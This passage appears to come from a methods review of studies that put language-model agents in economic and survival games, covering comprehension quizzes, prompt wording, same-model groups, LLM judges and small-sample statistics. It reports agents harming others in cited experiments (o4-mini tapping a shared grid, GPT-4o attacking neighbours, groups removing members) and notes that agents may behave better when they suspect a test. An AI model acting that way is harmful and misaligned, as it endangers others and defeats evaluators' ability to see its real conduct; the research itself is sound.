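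Reasoning can also lead to cooperation when the other player is likely to reason the same way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes nine models playing a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player was. Six went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Cooperating makes sense at 100% because two players who are sure to make the same choice both do better if they cooperate. Models followed this logic more closely with more reasoning effort, although cooperation was much harder with more than two players. Each figure is based on only ten answers, but a study of same-model groups should still record whether agents know they are playing copies of themselves.

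When a whole group depends on one supply, reasoning can lead agents to take less, as the GovSim results and DeepSeek-R1's long-lasting groups in Gupta and colleagues' fishery suggest. But a group can also survive by harming others, as the reasoning model o4-mini did in DECIDE-SIM when it tapped the grid. Extended reasoning also helped groups in the hard version of Rehm's fishery, but all the successful groups had removed members.

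No one appears to have compared how reasoning affects rescues in a survival game where saving a neighbour benefits the agent and in one where it doesn't. The comparison would help show whether reasoning makes agents less willing to rescue or just better at calculating their own interest. Suppose that in the first version, saving a neighbour takes 2 units of food now, but losing that neighbour means 6 fewer units later because the two gather food together. A self-interested agent that calculates well should give. In the second version, losing the neighbour doesn't reduce the agent's food, so the same agent should refuse. If reasoning increases rescues in the first version and reduces them in the second, better calculation is the likely cause. If it reduces them in both, something else is making the agents less generous.

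## Ruling out wording, misunderstanding and chance

An agent that keeps its food while a neighbour starves may be selfish, but it may also have misread the rules, reacted to a single word in the prompt or had no way to hand the food over. Apparent kindness can have equally mundane causes. Researchers should check for misunderstanding first, because if an agent has the rules backwards, they can learn very little from its behaviour in any later test.

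### Does the agent know the rules?

A short quiz is the easiest way to test whether an agent understands the game. For a survival game, it could ask how much food the agent will have left if it gives away 2 units, what happens to a player who reaches zero, and which players are short of food. The agent should answer in a separate session, because questions about starving neighbours might influence how it plays. Researchers should also count illegal moves and check that agents use what they already hold. The robots in *Survival Games* would have failed the second check, because they died with most of their food uneaten. If an agent plays differently when the prompt gives the correct quiz answers, that also suggests it had misunderstood the game.

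Sometimes the prompt causes the problem. Masumori and Ikegami's standing instructions allow an agent to attack anyone in its local view, but the form it fills in each turn specifies an adjacent agent. If the simulation enforced the narrower rule, some attacks would have failed. That could explain why one agent survived to report that its neighbour had attacked it.

An agent that misreads a game's scoring can look generous. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, scored a repeated prisoner's dilemma in penalties, so lower numbers were better. Option A brought a penalty of 0 or 6, depending on the other player's choice, and option B brought 2 or 10, so A was the selfish choice. An agent that mistook the penalties for prizes would choose B, and the researchers would count it as a cooperator. The mistake is easy to make, since the paper itself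 at one point ranks the numbers as if 10 were the best result.

Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned more towards A when the penalties were a tenth of their normal size. Huynh and colleagues suspect that the model, when playing in Vietnamese, was trying to maximise its penalties. That explanation doesn't work with the normal payoffs, because B always brings the larger penalty. But the paper's table for the small penalties swaps the two unequal outcomes, so A brings the larger penalty there. Asking the model to state the penalty for each outcome, and whether it wanted a high or a low total, would have helped to distinguish selfishness from confusion.

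### The same game in other words

The next test keeps the payoffs fixed and changes the story, the stated goal, and the names and order of the actions, one at a time. Bin Tareaf separates changes that present the same information differently from those that add something, such as a moral tone or a selfish personality. Additions shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes of presentation did so in 8 of 71. Most models therefore behaved similarly when the presentation changed, but one cooperated 58 percentage points less when the prompt listed the two actions in the opposite order, so its result can't be used as evidence of how generous it is.

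Changing the stated goal is different, because it should change how an agent plays. Xie and colleagues tell every agent to maximize its own total payoff, so their games can't show how much of the behaviour comes from that goal.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the same dictator game instruction and ran each up to ten times on eight models. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku nearly always split the money evenly. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less stable and gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin".

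They also varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Replacing "You are a helpful assistant" with the longer system prompt of DeepSeek's own product made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. A model may therefore play the same game differently in a laboratory than in the product people use.

A result that holds under one change of wording may not hold under another. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" and with plain "attack", and report similar behaviour but give no figures. Yet GPT-4o attacked far less often after they added one sentence about a simulation game. Translation is also worth trying. Huynh and colleagues found that in a three-player public goods game, GPT-4o agents with a cooperative personality contributed much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral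 Large agents contributed about equally in both.

### Has the model seen this game before?

Teo claims that models reproduce textbook solutions to famous games. A researcher can test this by disguising the game, as in the currency trade that replaced the dictator game, but a new story can also change what seems fair.

Another way is to keep the familiar game but change the numbers so that the familiar answer earns fewer points. In one of Bin Tareaf's versions of the ultimatum game, players divide 100 points, and a responder who rejects the offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should therefore reject any offer below 40. The study classes a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its decisions fit the new numbers, and as following the script if at most 30% do.

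Only one of the twelve models set its threshold where the payoffs implied it should be, and it was the only one trained to reason. Two moved their threshold part of the way there, two moved it in the wrong direction and three never had one. All twelve are fairly small, so larger models may do better.

A survival game could use the same trick. For example, its rules could make food spoil when it changes hands, so that a gift helps nobody. An agent that understands this rule and still gives food to a starving neighbour is probably following a familiar story about kindness.

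The prompt can also reveal which game the model is playing. Xie and colleagues' prompt begins by telling the agent it is an expert playing, for example, a "10-round Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma". This makes it hard to tell whether a model is responding to the payoffs or to the name. Bin Tareaf asks each model, outside the game, whether it can name the experiment from its instructions, and adds a version whose prompt includes the name. Comparing the two versions shows how much the name alone changes the model's behaviour.

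An agent might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers can search its written reasoning for remarks about experiments or evaluations, and compare games with such remarks to games without them. Few studies of economic games report how often these remarks appear. Their absence is only weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test, because it may recognize one without writing that down.

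### Would it do the same with other players?

Agents in a same-model group only face situations that their own model creates. A model that always offers half never receives a low offer, so researchers can't tell from its games whether it would reject one. To avoid this problem, Bin Tareaf gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, in twenty games each. In a survival game, researchers could place each model next to the same scripted neighbour, who always runs out of food on the same turn.

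Identical agents can also seem to have reached an agreement because they all saw the options in the same order. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and tried to settle on one name from a list of ten. When every copy saw the names in the same order, they appeared to agree without negotiation. When each copy got its own random order, seven of eight models took one and a half to two and a half times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Four copies that vote to remove the same player may likewise have picked the first name on the list, so researchers should shuffle the list of players for each agent.

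The other half of the test is to run a mixed group. Xie and colleagues pair each model with every type of opponent in their pool and run 50 games per pairing. If an agent shares only with copies of itself, as the contrast between Gemini's games in So Long Sucker might suggest, a single average for that model is misleading.

### Could the agent have helped?

A count of refusals should include only the turns on which an agent could see the need, had something to spare and could deliver it. DECIDE-SIM's low gift count doesn't meet this standard because its agents could transfer power only at the discussion table. In Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape trial, an agent that didn't ask for help may have been saving energy, since sending a message used 1 unit and each agent had only 20.

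Xie and colleagues build this condition into some of their measures. They define forgiveness as how often an agent cooperates after an opponent has defected and then cooperated again. If the opponent never defects, the agent's forgiveness rate is undefined rather than zero.

An agent may also turn away a hungry agent because that agent cheated it earlier. In *You Only Align Once*, agents can break a promise to deliver sugar or spice, and their partners can lower their trust and avoid them from then on. The log should show how each pair has treated one another, so that readers can distinguish these refusals from refusals to help a stranger.

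Before running any language model, a researcher can check whether the game lets players give to their neighbours. The researcher puts a simple program that always tries to give in the agent's place and counts how many of its gifts arrive. If even this program can't rescue its neighbours, the game is preventing the rescue.

### Who decides what counts as selfish?

Many studies use a language model to label other models' messages or reasoning. To test the labels, people should label a sample themselves without seeing the model's answers. The study should then report how far the two agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

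κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose people find 5 refusals among 100 messages, and the model doing the labelling finds none. They agree on 95 messages, but kappa is 0 because a labeller that marked every message "not a refusal" without reading it would agree on the same 95.

Xie and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, although it is also one of the 11 models they test. Three experts labelled 200 games to check the judge, and the paper reports strong agreement but gives no figure for it. The paper's kappa of 0.82 measures agreement between two people while they developed the labels. The main findings held with a second judge, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the judge favoured models from its own company. They run the judge five times on each record, which removes random slips but not a consistent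 bias. None of their 15 message labels covers refusing a request for help, so a study of refusal would need to add one.

Einwiller and colleagues had each model label its own answers in their dictator games, so differences between models could partly reflect how they labelled answers rather than how they divided the money. They also dropped answers in which a model declined to divide the money. If a model declines mostly when it would otherwise have kept everything, dropping those answers makes it look more generous than it is.

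### Can five out of six be luck?

In the no-food trials, GPT-4o attacked its neighbour five times out of six under the standard prompt and once out of six with the extra sentence about a game. The standard deviations indicate six trials and rule out twelve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 shared in 16.7% of its trials and made an average of 0.333 gifts, with a standard deviation of 0.816. Two gifts in one of six trials would give exactly these figures, while four gifts over two of twelve trials would give a standard deviation of 0.78 or 0.89.

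A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true attack rates reasonably compatible with a count. For five attacks in six trials, the exact interval is 36% to 99.6%, and for one attack in six it is 0.4% to 64%. GPT-4.1 never attacked in six trials, but its true rate could still be as high as 46%.

Fisher's exact test compares the two prompts. Six of GPT-4o's twelve trials contained an attack. If the extra sentence made no difference, all 924 ways of distributing those six among the twelve trials would be equally likely. In 74 of them, the split between the prompts is at least as uneven as the observed five to one. The p-value is 74/924, or 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The sentence may well have reduced GPT-4o's attacks, but six trials per prompt aren't enough to establish that.

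The same test can compare models. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o made five attacks and GPT-4.1 made none, a difference with a p-value of 0.015. Gemini 2.5 Pro made three attacks. The p-value for its difference from GPT-4o is 0.55, so these trials provide almost no evidence that GPT-4o is the more aggressive of the two.

Masumori and Ikegami tested the extra sentence on eight models, which made it more likely that at least one would show a striking change by chance. A simple correction is to divide the significance threshold of 0.05 by eight. With six trials per prompt, only a change from six attacks to none, or the reverse, would meet the stricter threshold.

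### How many trials would settle it

If GPT-4o's true rates were exactly five in six and one in six, an experiment with six trials per prompt would produce a p-value below 0.05 only 38% of the time. Twelve trials per prompt would raise that to 91%. Smaller differences take many more trials:

| True attack rates | Trials per prompt | Chance of a p-value below 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 83% and 17% | 6 | 38% |
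| 83% and 17% | 12 | 91% |
| 70% and 30% | 28 | About 80% |
| 60% and 40% | 107 | About 80% |

Planning for one of the lower rows is safer. With six trials per prompt, a difference has to reach 83 percentage points to be significant, so the significant differences found in such small experiments tend to be larger than the true differences. Repeating the no-food trial twelve times per prompt would take little effort. If GPT-4o then attacked in ten of twelve trials with one prompt and two of twelve with the other, the percentages would be the same as before, but the p-value would be 0.003, which is still significant after the correction for eight models.

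More repetitions don't help when a model always gives the same answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), participants could give up to 30 cents to a person the study calls either "Bayesian" or "Egalitarian". Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the Bayesian nothing and the Egalitarian 15 cents every time. The researchers ran no significance test on its answers. They would learn more from rewording the two prompts than from collecting another thousand identical answers, which would only show again how the model responds to that wording.

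Conversely, with enough trials, a difference too small to matter can still be statistically significant, as in GPT-4o's results in the same game. Its gifts to the two recipients differed with a p-value of 0.001, but the median gift was 15 cents in both cases. The effect size was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for people.

### Four agents in one game are not four results

Agents in the same game affect one another. If one empties the battery, the other three all go short, and if one starts a fight, its neighbours may fight back. An agent's successive decisions are also linked, because it remembers what happened. Treating each agent or each decision as independent evidence usually makes a result look more certain than it is.

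Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the total number of decisions, *m* is the number in each game, and ρ is how alike decisions within a game are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Huynh and colleagues report 40 games with 400 decisions per setting, or ten decisions a game. If ρ were 0.3, the 400 decisions would be worth about 108 independent ones. If every game settled into one repeated choice, they would be worth 40.

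Shortage can also make players' outcomes negatively correlated. When four players need 3 units each and have 9 between them, one player's survival makes another's less likely. A competent group might save exactly three players every time, so the survival rate would vary less than if the players' outcomes were independent, and ρ in the formula would be negative.

The simplest solution in both cases is to calculate one figure per game, such as the number of survivors or the share of opportunities that led to a gift, and compare games. Ten games with four agents each then provide ten results. Bin Tareaf is stricter than most. Some conditions in that study have two runs of 50 games each, and the paper describes their results without a statistical test because two runs are too few for one.

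### A checklist for published results

- Did the agents pass a quiz on the rules, and did they use the resources they already had?
- Did the result survive changes to the story and to the names and order of the actions?
- What goal did the prompt set?
- Did the agents follow the payoffs when the textbook answer stopped paying?
- Did the model play against anyone other than copies of itself?
- On how many turns could an agent have seen the need and met it?
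- If a model labelled the behaviour, how closely did people agree with it?
- How many separate games did the researchers run, and how wide are the intervals?
- Which version of the model played, and has anyone tested a newer one?
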